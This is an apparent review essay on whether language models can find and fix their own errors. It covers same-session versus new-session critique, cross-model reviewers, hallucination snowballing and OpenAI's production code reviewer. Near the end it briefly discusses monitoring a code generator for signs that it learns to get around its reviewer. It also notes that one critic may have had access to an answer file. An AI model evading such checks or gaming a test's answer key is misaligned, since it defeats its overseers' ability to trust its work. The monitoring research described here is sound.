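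Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on the same datasets. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the use of the answer key. The earlier researchers had stopped the review as soon as the model's answer was right, so a right answer could never become wrong. This way, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But most of that gain requires no ability to find errors. If GPT-3.5 had picked an untried option at random each time its answer didn't match the key, two more tries would have fixed half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy to 87.9%.

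### What the changed answers reveal

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Their figures for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K support a weaker conclusion.

After two reviews, 74.7% of GPT-3.5's answers were the same as at the start, and 74.7% were correct. Both groups include the right answers that it kept. The other unchanged answers are wrong ones that it kept, and the other correct answers are wrong ones that it fixed, so it must have fixed as many wrong answers as it kept. Wrong answers made up 24.1% of the total at the start. GPT-3.5 therefore changed at least half of its wrong answers and at most 17.5% of its right ones.

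So the changes were concentrated among the errors. Accuracy fell anyway, because GPT-3.5 started with three times as many right answers as wrong ones, and changing a wrong answer does not always make it right. This pattern could arise without error detection, as could the results in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, but a fall in accuracy after review doesn't prove that detection was at chance.

### When review in the same conversation helps

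A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no study in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback that it had produced in response to a prompt. Self-correction did work under three conditions:

- reliable feedback from outside the model
- large-scale fine-tuning for self-correction
- a task with properties that make it exceptionally suitable

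The survey separates what a model can correct by itself from whether it can improve on the best first answer it could have given. Huang and colleagues show why the quality of the first answer matters. On CommonGen-Hard, a test of writing under constraints, an earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its review prompt described the task more fully than its original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

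Review also uses extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more answers. In one test on GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each question, then debated by revising their answers in light of the others'. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disagrees with Huang and colleagues, reporting that models can correct themselves when the prompt is neutral and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is zero. It attributes earlier failures to biased prompts and to temperature. But Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature with a fairly neutral prompt, and both became less accurate, so these two conditions are not enough in general. The evidence that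 they help comes from four models, mostly on CommonSenseQA, and has no error bars.

### Reasoning models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, before developers widely trained models to reason at length. That training changes how often a model corrects itself. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training datasets. The median example contained none in five ordinary instruction datasets, compared with 30 in one large dataset of text by reasoning models and 170 in another.

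As with Qwen3-14B, adding "Wait" brought two other ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts, averaged over the three datasets in *Self-Correction Bench*:

| Ordinary model | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7% |

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced mistakes into models' written reasoning in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They found that a range of open models, including models not trained in long reasoning, often corrected the mistakes. The researchers suggest that reasoning training amplifies an existing ability, which fits the effect of "Wait".

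These tests use planted errors, and nobody asks the model for a review. There is less evidence about reasoning models reviewing their own finished answers on request. In Rahmani and colleagues' TruthfulQA test, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved most on free answers, but by only about six questions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark covering commonsense reasoning, mathematics and code, also reports that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, but the methods it tests include external feedback and fine-tuning, which Kamoi and colleagues had already identified as conditions for success.

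### Claims that a model rejects in a new session

The most optimistic results for new sessions come from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 of each:

- **Prime numbers:** whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The right answer was always yes.
- **Senators:** whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The right answer was always no.
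- **Flights:** whether a traveler could get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights. The right answer was always no.

When the models got a question wrong, they went on to justify the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly indicated that it is not.

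In what Zhang and colleagues call hallucination snowballing, a first error leads the model to make further false claims that it would otherwise reject. To measure this, they extracted the factors, senator or flights cited in each wrong answer and asked the same model about them in a new session.

| Task | Model | Wrong answers | False justifications recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 (36.9%) |
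| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (92.5%) |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 (64.1%) |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74.3%) |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 (96.6%) |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94.3%) |

The paper gives averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's average includes a figure of 68.6% for senators, which does not match the reported count of 98 out of 153. If the count is right, ChatGPT's average is 66%.

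Some false claims recurred in a new session. For example, GPT-4 falsely said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. In a new session, it repeated the claim and added that he had graduated in 1917. Starting a new session could not help in this case because the false claim did not depend on the original conversation.

### Why early commitment gives a high figure

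Zhang and colleagues chose questions that would make the models commit to an answer too early. ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96%. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but testing for primality or following a chain of flights takes many sequential steps. The researchers cite theoretical results that a model cannot solve large enough versions of these problems within a single token's computation, assuming some widely believed conjectures. The first word is therefore often little better than a guess, and the model then writes an explanation to fit it.

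This produces errors that are unusually easy to catch, nearly all of them slips as defined earlier. GPT-4 needed no new information to reject 13 as a factor of 9677, only one division that it had not done before answering.

Asking the models to reason before answering confirms this. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, a 95% drop without any critic, and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. Models that now reason by default should make few errors of this kind, so the 87% is weak evidence of how many of their errors a new session would catch.

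Snowballing persisted, however. GPT-4 could recognize the false claims in 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers. In one chain of reasoning, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, and in a separate session it recognized that the third did not exist.

The test also made recognition easier in two ways. The researchers picked out the claim to check, so the model never had to search an answer for the mistake. And they included only justifications for wrong answers, so a model that answered "no" to every question about a factor would have scored 100% on prime numbers. The study has no false-alarm rate, which would reveal such a bias.

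The 87% figure also does not measure the difference between reviewing a mistake in the same conversation and in a new one, because Zhang and colleagues did not ask about the same factor or flight in the original conversation. GPT-4 might also have rejected it there if asked directly.

### Few corrections in Tsui's natural-error test

Tsui got much less encouraging results with natural errors. Existing collections of model answers to mathematics and factual questions supplied mistakes that Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had made and left uncorrected. Tsui showed each model its own wrong answers in the user's turn, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

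The 64.5% blind spot rate for planted errors has no meaningful equivalent for natural mistakes, because Tsui selected only answers that the model had failed to correct in its own turn. Accuracy in that turn is therefore zero by construction, and the blind spot rate would be 100% even if the model later corrected only one answer.

Tsui calls the result a lower bound on the share of errors a model had the knowledge to catch. That holds only if every success reflects knowledge that the model did not use the first time. But if a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, a new attempt after a failure would also succeed 10% of the time, even if the model did not detect the error in its first solution. Some of the 4.3% to 10.8% could come from such lucky second attempts.

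In the test, these models rarely fixed their own mistakes in a new context, but they may have noticed mistakes that they didn't fix. The test doesn't show how often they noticed a mistake.

### Why the results differ so much

Zhang and colleagues' 87% and Tsui's 4.3% to 10.8% measure different abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had to reject one false claim that the researchers had already found. Tsui gave models a whole answer without asking them to check it, and they had to produce the correct answer. Tsui cites earlier work that attributes weak self-correction partly to difficulty in locating errors, a step that Zhang and colleagues' procedure removed. GPT-4 was also much stronger than any of the three models Tsui tested.

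The selection of errors probably matters too. Tsui's models did much better on other models' genuine mistakes in PRM800K-SC than on their own mistakes in ProcessBench, the larger of the two mathematics collections:

| Model | Other models' mistakes | Own mistakes | Own mistakes, without the two hardest problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
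| Qwen2 7B | 65.8% | 6.1% | 10.5% |

All three columns show mistakes in the user's turn, so the model's position in the conversation can't explain the differences. The problems differ between columns, but leaving out the hardest sets closes only a small part of the gap for the Qwen models. A more likely reason is that Qwen can solve some of the problems that another model got wrong, whereas its own mistakes are by definition on problems it failed at least once. Tests that use other models' errors or planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how many of its own errors a model will correct in a new session.

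The errors Zhang and colleagues studied were also the models' own, but answering "Yes" or "No" early had caused the models to fail on problems they could usually solve. When a model reasons step by step and still gets the answer wrong, it is more likely to lack the necessary knowledge or skill. Near-chance self-critique on TruthfulQA is consistent with this, since those answers also included written reasoning.

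A new session's recall thus depends heavily on why the first answer was wrong. It should be high when the model answered hastily, and may be very low when the error was a small model's best attempt at a hard problem.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

Errors can also snowball from one reply to the next. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write new replies with different parts of the history in context. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history.

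| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| Earlier user messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | Often better |
| Only the previous exchange | Often about the same |
| Earlier user messages, without the replies | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The researchers attribute part of this to context pollution, in which errors or habits from earlier replies spread to later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then asked to use t-SNE instead. The model wrote correct code without its earlier reply in context, but with it, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug.

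Claude Haiku 4.5 found context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. In 39 of those cases, the reply followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction. Another 30 reused unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a false fact.

To test whether long contexts in general were responsible, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the replies that Claude had flagged. None of the 96 cases of these three types remained. This control is weaker than it seems, because a reply cannot repeat an error from text that has been removed. Because the researchers retested only flagged replies, they also would not have seen any new problems that the unrelated text caused elsewhere.

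In the main comparison, the earlier replies came from the original chatbot logs, not from the model under test. Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly in cases where the model had written the text itself, so using logged replies might understate the effect. In tests with each model's own replies, leaving them out often gave about the same quality as keeping them.

The study's results suggest giving a separate-context critic the user's earlier messages without the model's replies. This would keep most of what the user asked for and remove much of the text that could mislead the critic. However, the study did not have the models look for errors.

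### False claims that follow one another

Errors can also spread within a single long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models of different sizes write long factual answers, then used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two likelihoods grew with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71.

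| Model | Risk after a supported claim | Approximate risk after an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% |

The larger model is less likely to make a false claim in either situation, but a first false claim raises its risk of making another by about 21 points, compared with 6 for the smaller model. Some of this increase may reflect subject matter, since neighboring claims often concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti partly controls for this by using only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims.

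The paper's broader claim, that bigger models are less reliable, is harder to accept. It is based on the relative rise in error rate between the start and end of an answer. On one set of biographies, Qwen3 0.6B began with 97% of its claims unsupported, so its error rate could rise by at most 3%. Qwen3 32B's error rate began at about 14% and roughly tripled, but the model was still far more accurate than Qwen3 0.6B at the end of the answer.

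Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. When a model's word probabilities differed sharply from those of a stronger model, the intervention made the most unusual disagreements less likely while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Many of the errors that followed the first one were therefore avoidable, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that check claims before writing them.

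Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times, and high variation can be a sign that the model is guessing. The most relevant result for error detection is that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. A detector based on the model's own uncertainty would therefore tend to miss the later false claims, which were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. Asking about each claim in a new session, as Zhang and colleagues did, might reveal the uncertainty again, but Chakrabarti did not test this.

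## Reviewing documents and code in a fresh session or with another model

A document or program can contain several errors, so a critic has to search for them instead of giving a single verdict. Song compared critique in the same session with critique in a new session on this task in *Cross-Context Review*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its first version claimed a clear advantage for the new session, and its second version corrects that claim.

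### Four kinds of review

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 texts, all in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then used new sessions to plant five errors in each text. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. Another credited OpenAI with a protocol Anthropic created.

Claude reviewed every text three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The table gives the corrected results, which leave out one run of 30 reviews.

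| Session | What the critic sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | The text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same, first review | The conversation and the text | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New | The request and the text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same, second review | The conversation, the text and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song calculated each measure for every review and then averaged, so the F1 column is not exactly the harmonic mean of the other two.

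The critic in a new session had slightly lower recall on the planted errors than the critic in a single same-session review. Its F1 was still 1.5 points higher because its precision was higher. Critics in every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

### The correction to the first version

The first version reported an F1 of 24.6% for a single same-session review and described the difference from 28.6% as significant (p = 0.008). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. But the test used only the first of the three runs, which was the only run where the new session with the text alone scored highest.

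| Condition | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session, with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the remarks in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the remarks were unedited model output and excluded the run. The other runs by Claude also lack the model's raw output, so Song describes them as unverified.

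With the doubtful run excluded and the remaining runs averaged for each text, the new session's advantage over a single same-session review is not significant (p = 0.26). With that run included, the p-value is 0.021, which is still not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The first version also reported that new sessions helped most with critical errors, catching 40% of them compared with 29%. That comparison includes the excluded run, and with only 30 critical errors, the difference is about three errors per run.

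The new session's advantage over a second same-session review remained significant after adjustment (adjusted p = 0.004). However, in the second review the critic was told that it may have missed something and should focus on parts it had not yet pointed out. This instruction invites speculative remarks, and a critic that follows it may leave out errors it has already reported. If only the second list is scored, those omissions count as misses. The result supports using a new session instead of asking "are you sure you found everything?", but it is weaker evidence that the conversation itself makes a critic worse.

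### Did the same-session critic see the conversation?

Song ran all the reviews, including the same-session ones, through a tool in Anthropic's Claude Code software that starts an independent session with its own context window and carries nothing over. A same-session critic would therefore have the earlier conversation only if someone supplied it again. In the experiment's script, the review request comes after that conversation, but Song did not record the prompts these sessions received, so it is unclear whether the experiment compared same-context with separate-context critique.

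Even if the sessions followed the script, they were a poor test of whether a model defends its own work. The review request repeats the text to be checked, so the planted errors would appear in the user's turn. Claude planted them elsewhere, so the reasoning behind them would be missing. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found would therefore have had little chance to appear. If the original text was still in the conversation, the same-session critic could also have found the planted errors by comparing the two versions.

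For these reasons, the small difference Song found is only weak evidence about the context gap for natural errors. It is not good evidence that the gap is zero for planted errors either, since the F1 of the new-session reviews alone varied by more than 13 points between runs.

### The effect of seeing the request

The text-only critic saw neither the request nor the conversation. Giving a new session both the request and the text helps to separate the two effects. F1 was 27.1% when the critic had the conversation, 23.8% when it had only the request and the text, and 28.6% when it had only the text.

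When both critics knew what the user had asked for, the critic in the new session scored 3.3 points lower. Song did not test this difference for significance, and the prompts also differed in wording. The 4.8-point gain from removing the request is not significant after correction.

Song suggests that the request may anchor the critic, drawing its attention to whether the text does what the user wanted and away from other flaws. In a later experiment with critics from other developers, withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences either. A critic can find most errors like the Saturday one from the text alone, but it needs the request to tell whether the text departs from what the user asked for, so these results don't justify withholding the request in ordinary use.

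### How a program counted the errors

Song's matching program gave each remark 3 points for naming a planted error's exact line or 1 for naming a line within five lines of it, up to 4 for shared keywords, and 1 for the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match, so a remark that named the right line counted as a catch even if it described a different problem. Song did not check by hand how often this happened, or how many of the false alarms were real flaws that Claude had not planted.

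The language of the reviews may also have biased the scores. In the first run, 20 of the 30 new-session reviews of the text alone were in English, while the program searched for Korean keywords, which could have lowered the new session's score. But Claude may reason better in English, which would have raised it.

### Further rounds of review

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second round of critique in another new session helps. The study used the same 30 texts and model, but with Korean prompts and a revised matching program. The second critic received the text alone, the text with the first critic's questions, or the text with those questions and another session's answers. Song then pooled the remarks from both rounds.

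| Procedure | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 19.7% | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| Second round with the text alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 16.8% | 26.3% |

With questions and answers, false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47 per text. Recall also rose, from 52.9% to 60.7%, although Song wrote in a later paper that the study found no improvement in recall. Song gives two reasons for the false alarms. A critic asked for more errors may invent some once it has found the obvious ones, and a critic that sees questions and answers may start to criticize the answers instead of the text. In a pilot, three of four new remarks on one text were about the answers.

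Song concludes that the best number of reviews is one. That is true for F1, but whether a second round is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. The first review raised about two false alarms for every planted error it found, while the second round with questions and answers raised about nine for each additional error. That many false alarms may be acceptable for software that controls a medical device, but a waste of time for a presentation script.

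The scoring also exaggerates the decline. If two reviews report the same planted error, the duplicate lowers precision, although a user could merge them. Without this penalty, the F1 calculated from the averages is about 41% for one review and 35% for two independent ones, a difference of 6 points instead of 11.

The independent second review found few new errors, which is the most useful result for the theory of slips and false beliefs. The first review caught an average of 2.67 of the five planted errors, or 53%. The second caught 0.43 of the remaining 2.33, or 18%. As the theory predicts, the errors that remained after one review were harder for the same model to find. But these errors were planted, so the model may have missed them for some reason other than a false belief.

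The absolute scores are also unstable. One review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6% in the first experiment and 37.6% in this one. Song attributes the rise to the revised matching program, but that can't fully explain it, because Claude made 9.3 remarks per text in this study and 4.5 in the first, and matching doesn't affect the number of remarks. The reviews must have changed too, so neither study's recall is a reliable estimate of what a user should expect.

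### Adding a critic from another developer

If a second review by the same model finds few new errors, a different model might find more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, another single-author preprint, Song had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same 30 texts. These 540 reviews brought the total to 900, including the earlier ones by Claude.

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any critic, 32.1% when it saw only the text, but this was not significantly higher than Claude's 28.6% in a new session. A larger difference appeared when Song combined two reviews and counted the planted errors that at least one review found.

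| Two reviews, each seeing only the text | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews did (adjusted p = 0.006). This may be because the two models miss different errors, or because GPT-5.4 is the better critic. On its own, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 texts with complete data. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that is not significant (adjusted p = 0.18).

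The 56.7% and 42.7% are also the best results for each kind of pair. Across different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors under the same specified instructions. GPT-5.4's score is also in doubt because it may have had access to the answer file. It ran in agent software that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's remarks mention the file, but this doesn't prove that it had no access.

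A third model added little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as well, the combined recall rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Song suggests using the same model to review code and a different one to review documentation, but the results behind this suggestion are a poor basis for choosing a critic. When Claude and GPT-5.4 saw only the text, Claude scored higher on code (40.7% to 29.8%) and GPT-5.4 scored higher on documents (40.7% to 24.5%). But in *More Rounds, More Noise*, Claude's F1 was higher on the same documents (44.6%) than on code (35.4%). Scoring English reviews against Korean keywords may have caused part of the original pattern.

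A critic from another developer can also raise false alarms because of its own training. By a keyword count, this caused 9.4% of the outside critics' false alarms, most often when the critic claimed that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist. A model may make the same mistake about any product released after it was trained, so it helps to supply the relevant documentation.

### How much the critics' findings overlap

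Song measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors both critics found divided by the number at least one found. In the mixed pair above, Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the 85 errors, an overlap of 41.2%. Song reports a 52.2% overlap between two Claude reviews in new sessions.

The 41.2% and 52.2% figures are not directly comparable because the first comes from one run of each model with the errors from all 30 texts combined, while the second averages the overlap for each text over many pairs of runs. The averages below all use the same method, but the critics from other developers also saw the request.

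| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, both in a new session | 52.2% |
| Claude twice, both in the same session | 61.8% |
| Claude once in a new session and once in the same session | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 59.3% |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude in a new session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

The gap between 52.2% and 46.1% is only 6 points. Overlap can also be low when the second critic adds nothing. If one critic finds 60 errors and another finds 30 of those 60 and no others, the overlap is only 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap with Claude, and its recall of 20.0% was the lowest of any critic.

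The 59.9% figure is the most relevant to the context gap. Claude's new-session and same-session reviews overlapped about as much as two reviews of the same kind, so there is no sign that moving to a new session changed which planted errors Claude found. The doubts about how the same-session reviews ran also apply here.

### Errors that different models share

Two critics can miss many of the same errors even when their findings differ. Claude and GPT-5.4 had a combined recall of 56.7%, compared with the about 64% expected if their detections had been statistically independent.

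*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

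Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for cross-model critique, since people will usually want a strong critic for a strong generator. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the pattern, though. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors.

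The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss. Suppose the second model correctly answers half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of the rest. It would then share 30% of the first model's errors. A critic that works out its own answer and compares would approve those 30% and have reason to object to the other 70%.

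When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Recent models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Disagreement between models could therefore have exposed nearly all the errors, but it would not have shown which model was right, and objections from weaker models would have caused many false alarms.

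### Natural errors in programs and mathematics

Independent studies have tested separate-context critique on natural errors, with either the same model or a different one as the critic. The studies described here have no same-session condition, so they don't replicate Song's main comparison.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for 116 competitive programming tasks. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's in a new prompt that contained the task and the program. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

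| Writer | Critic | Programs that pass | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own failing programs in a new context, far more than the 4% to 11% of natural errors that the small models in Tsui's test corrected. Some of these fixes may be lucky second attempts, since the study has no control in which GPT-5.5 writes a second program without seeing the first. A fix can also be trivial, as when Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading GPT-5.5's program.

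A different model was not always a better critic. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that worked and fixed only 3 that failed. In one case it replaced a correct method with one that failed the tests. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs raised the pass rate to 89.7%, just below what Claude achieved by writing the programs itself. As in Song's experiment, the benefit may come mainly from the critic's ability rather than from using a different model. The prompt probably made the results worse, because it required the critic to output a whole program and included no separate step for deciding whether to change anything.

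Tanveer (2026) did ask for a separate verdict in the single-author pilot *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 mathematics competition problems, 52 of them correctly. Three models then accepted or rejected each solution after seeing the problem and the end of the solution. When a critic rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

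| Critic | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 18 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 52% |

Here Gemini caught 85% of its own errors, while a model from another family caught 56%, but Gemini also rejected 35% of its own correct answers. This is the opposite of the usual worry about self-critique, that a model approves its own work too readily. Final accuracy rose significantly only with gpt-oss-20b as the critic, to 64%, but this was not significantly higher than the 58% with Gemini as the critic.

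The verdicts do not show which of the two is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single critic could produce both results by objecting more or less readily, as in the earlier example with three bands of ratings. In addition, about 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as approvals, which can only have lowered both its recall and its false-alarm rate.

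Larger studies favor a critic from another model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that such a critic is often more useful than the generator itself or a model from the same family, partly because models tend to favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. *Beyond Solving*, apparently an account of the same research, covers 37 models and nine benchmarks and finds that the benefit declines as the generator and the critic become more similar. Stronger models were worse at verifying their own answers but better at verifying those of other families. *Beyond Self-Checking* gives a correlation of 0.77 between generators and critics from the same family and 0.54 between those from different families, which is still far from independent.

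The evidence from ordinary software development comes from *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026), a single-author case study of one team's code. Two to four models reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, in sessions separate from the one that produced the code, and found 154 defects that a person then confirmed. Seven of the eight model versions each found 47% to 64% of the confirmed defects in the work they reviewed, while Gemini 3.1 found 15%. Of the confirmed defects, 56.5% were found by only one model, and the median overlap between models from different families was about 37%.

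These recall figures are too high because the list omits any defect that every model missed. A Claude model also helped draft the list, which may have favored Claude's reviews. Stone reports that adding a second provider raised average coverage from 33.6% to 57.1% of the defects. But this calculation treats a provider as having missed every defect in work it never reviewed, so part of the gain comes from more of the work being reviewed. No model reviewed the same code twice in the same form, so the study cannot show whether a second review by the same model would have found as many of the missed defects as a second provider did.

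## Separate-context checking in working systems

Software companies now use language models to review large amounts of code, and several systems that write mathematical proofs also use language models to check them. Their results give some idea of how useful separate-context critique is on real work, but it is much harder to tell how much the new context contributes, because these critics also have their own instructions, tools or training.

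### OpenAI's code reviewer

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before the change becomes part of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that reviews every pull request at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. The reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's code generator, are the same underlying model doing different tasks.

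The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical errors and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The researchers want comments that maximize

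P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a cost: the one the comment saves if it is right, the one of checking it, and the damage if it is wrong. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If the suspected bug would cost an hour later, the comment is worth making when it is at least 21% likely to be correct. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the comment must be at least 75% likely to be correct. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out many minor errors that it suspects, so its comments understate what it can detect.

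### What a change to the code shows

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how many comments are right. An author may act on a wrong comment because the change is easy, especially since Codex often helps to make it. An author may also ignore a real error that seems unimportant, or abandon the pull request. A figure of 46% could mean that 50 out of 100 comments were right and authors acted on 40 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, or that 70 were right and authors acted on 42 of those and 4 of the wrong ones.

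The difference between 46% and 53% is weak evidence that the reviewer does worse on code from its own model, because people may care less about fixing code they did not write, or find it easier to ask Codex for a new version.

Errors that the reviewer misses don't affect these percentages, because they produce no comment for the author to act on. A reviewer that finds 10% of the errors could have the same response rate as one that finds 60%. Trębacz and colleagues use the rate to look for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, and they conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. But the rate could stay the same even if Codex made errors that the reviewer couldn't detect.

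Bugs found later would be better evidence. The researchers report that fewer pull requests now need follow-up fixes after merging, but they give no figures.

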